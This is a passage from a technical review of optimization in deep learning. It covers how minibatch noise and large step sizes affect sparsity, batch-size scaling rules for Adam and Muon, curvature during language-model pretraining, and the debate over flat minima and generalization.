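Because the learning rate is fixed, this test isolates the effect of noise. But the language model trained for only about 4,800 steps. Drift along a manifold of minima takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or about 3 million at this learning rate, so the test could not have detected it. A pretraining run of a few hundred thousand steps would be too short as well. Vyas and colleagues also prove that noise of constant strength cannot help on a quadratic loss, but these assumptions exclude the drift.

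### Large steps and sparse features

Other evidence suggests that noise helps when training reuses the data. Geiping and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Smith, Elsen and De in which large batches did worse than small ones even after the learning rate was tuned. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet without weight decay, keeping the batch size at 256 and varying the learning rate and how long it stayed high.

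With large steps, the training loss plateaued at a high level until the learning rate dropped. A longer plateau led to a lower final test error. On CIFAR-100, without momentum or augmentation, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. Large steps also led to sparser features. In a late layer, the average share of units active on an image fell from 50–60% to 10–20%, counting units with nearly identical activity only once.

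One explanation for the benefit is an interaction between step size and noise. For squared error, an SGD step on one example is exactly a full-batch step with certain errors added to the labels, and the variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss. Large steps make the weights bounce between the two sides of a valley of the loss, which keeps the loss high and so keeps the noise from vanishing.

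Suppose a model has one weight θ and output xθ², with targets equal to x and loss ¼(x − xθ²)², which is zero at θ = 1. Near θ = 1, a step of size η multiplies the displacement from 1 by about 1 − 2ηx². If ηx² is slightly above 1 for every example, θ cannot settle at 1, but it does not diverge because the loss is not quadratic. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that for ηx² between 1 and 1.25, θ eventually jumps from one side of 1 to the other at every step.

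Minibatch noise and large steps both mattered in a diagonal linear network with 80 examples, 200 inputs and 20 non-zero coefficients. SGD found a sparse solution with large steps but not with small ones, and gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution. Similarly, Geiping and colleagues found that a higher learning rate helped full-batch training only when combined with a gradient penalty.

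The evidence from deep networks is less clear. Sweeps over η at a fixed batch size do not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the noise, because raising η also raises the noise strength η/B. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparser features cause the lower test error.

### Batch size in language-model pretraining

For language models, the results of Vyas and colleagues suggest that noise affects only efficiency: at a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means more accurate gradients but fewer steps. A common guide to this trade-off is the gradient noise scale,

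Tr S/‖∇L‖²

where S is the covariance of single-example gradients. At this batch size, the noise and the full gradient contribute equally to the average squared length of a minibatch gradient. The limit that Li, Malladi and Arora derived for the linear scaling rule is about twice this value if the original batch is much smaller.

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, measured the noise scale in 433 runs with AdamW. They trained image classifiers, language models on 20 billion tokens, and image diffusion models on 51 million images. The largest model had a billion weights. For each batch size, they picked the learning rate with the lowest validation loss. Across a 16-fold range of batch sizes, these runs reached similar losses and had similar noise scales throughout training. In some language and diffusion runs, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate gave an almost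 identical curve, as the square-root rule for Adam predicts. They ran each setting only once.

The noise scale was a poorer guide to the critical batch size, above which larger batches waste too much data. Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale tended to overestimate the critical batch size for classification and underestimate it for language and diffusion models. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) notes that the formula's derivation assumes SGD, whereas language models use Adam. The formula also requires the same curvature in every direction. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes direct measurements by Merrill and colleagues, who increased the batch size partway through training and compared the losses after a fixed number of tokens. The critical batch size started small, grew rapidly and then levelled off. The noise scale can underestimate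 the critical batch size by orders of magnitude.

The scaling rules do worse with Muon, a recent optimizer that makes the singular values of each matrix update roughly equal. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) derived an SDE rule for Muon. Their rule multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, while a rule based on a convergence bound uses the square root of that factor. They compared both with more than 200 other rules for a language model trained on 1.7 billion tokens, starting from a batch of 128,000 tokens. For batches of 1 million tokens or more, both theoretical rules did worse than leaving all settings unchanged. The best single rule kept the learning rates fixed and increased Muon's weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For a ResNet on CIFAR-5m, the square-root rule worked best.

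A noisy quadratic loss suggests why no single rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size B works. Suppose each step has a fixed length in each direction and only its sign depends on the gradient, as is approximately true of Muon in this model. If noise dominates, the average sign grows like √B, so the learning rate should also grow like √B. If the gradient dominates, a larger batch doesn't improve the sign, so the learning rate must grow like B to make up for the fewer steps. Which case applies depends on h²/c, the squared curvature divided by the noise variance. If c grows more slowly than h², as Zhang and colleagues found in small networks, the linear rule applies in sharp directions and the square-root rule in flat ones.

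Dang and colleagues tested this idea by raising the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining, using the square-root rule. They kept small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions. For most starting points, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the loss gap caused by the larger batch over the next 8% of training. Using 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3%. The effect vanished near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. They chose the directions by curvature and ignored differences in noise, so the test supports the role of curvature but not the full explanation.

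The best optimizer also depended on batch size, even after separate tuning for each size. SOAP had the lowest loss at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it ranked third and Shampoo, a related optimizer, ranked first.

### Curvature during pretraining

Even if noise does not improve the loss on fresh data, it can limit the curvature of the regions that training enters. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-weight language model on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They continued training from saved checkpoints with a quadratic approximation in place of the loss. From checkpoints 80% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 5% to 7% of the run. From early checkpoints, it failed almost at once. Analyses that assume a quadratic loss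 suit late training much better than early training.

Meterez and colleagues also restarted training with different learning rates and batch sizes to see which changes made it diverge. The runs were close to the edge of stability at every batch size. The step size set the limit for large batches, as in full-batch training, while noise set it for small and medium batches.

The earlier model with one weight and random curvature has the same two limits. The variance of the curvature across minibatches is proportional to 1/B, so at small batch sizes a run can become unstable well before ηh reaches 2. Meterez and colleagues note that a parallel study by Cai and others varied only the learning rate and found no edge of stability at small batch sizes. Separating the effect of noise from that of step size requires varying the batch size as well.

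The learning rate also determines much of the curvature at the end of training. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) followed language models trained with AdamW. The largest curvature, measured after Adam's rescaling of the weights, fell as the learning rate rose, stayed at the stability limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Decaying the learning rate can therefore undo some of the flattening that large steps produced.

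For larger models, they used a measure of curvature that takes less compute, needing only five or six evaluations of the loss. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. By this measure, curvature kept increasing during the training of the OLMo-2 language models they tested, which had up to 7 billion weights.

### Flatness and performance on new data

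Many arguments that minibatch noise helps assume that flatter minima perform better on new data. The best-known objection is that rescaling the weights can change the flatness of a minimum without changing the function. For example, all points on the positive branch of the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 give the same function, so drift toward the flattest one, (1, 1), cannot improve any prediction.

One reply is to use a sharpness measure that rescaling does not change. Adaptive sharpness does this by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations, its average-case version depends on the sum of Hᵢᵢwᵢ², which is w₂²w₁² + w₁²w₂² = 2 everywhere on the hyperbola. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures distances with the Fisher information matrix, which depends on how the model's output probabilities change with its weights.

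*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found no reliable link between performance and adaptive sharpness, a measure that removes the effect of rescaling. It tested networks trained from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, as well as fine-tuned image and language models. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so the sharper models sometimes did better. In several settings, sharper models also had lower error on data from a different distribution. Sharpness was more closely related to hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which helped performance in some settings and hurt it in others. Comparing runs at different learning rates can therefore produce a correlation between flatness and accuracy even if flatness has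 no effect of its own.

Huang and Deng defend the link between flatness and performance. They point out that SGD tends to find flatter solutions than gradient descent at the same learning rate, because noise makes training unstable at a lower curvature. They also propose replacing curvature with local entropy, which measures how many low-loss solutions lie near a given one. But local entropy still depends on the scale of the weights. The low-loss strip around the hyperbola is narrower at (4, ¼) than at (1, 1), so a circle of fixed radius contains fewer low-loss solutions around (4, ¼), although both points give the same function.

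*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that flatter minima are not always better. This fits the matrix-recovery experiments described earlier, in which Adam reduced its own measure of sharpness more than SGD did but had a higher test error.
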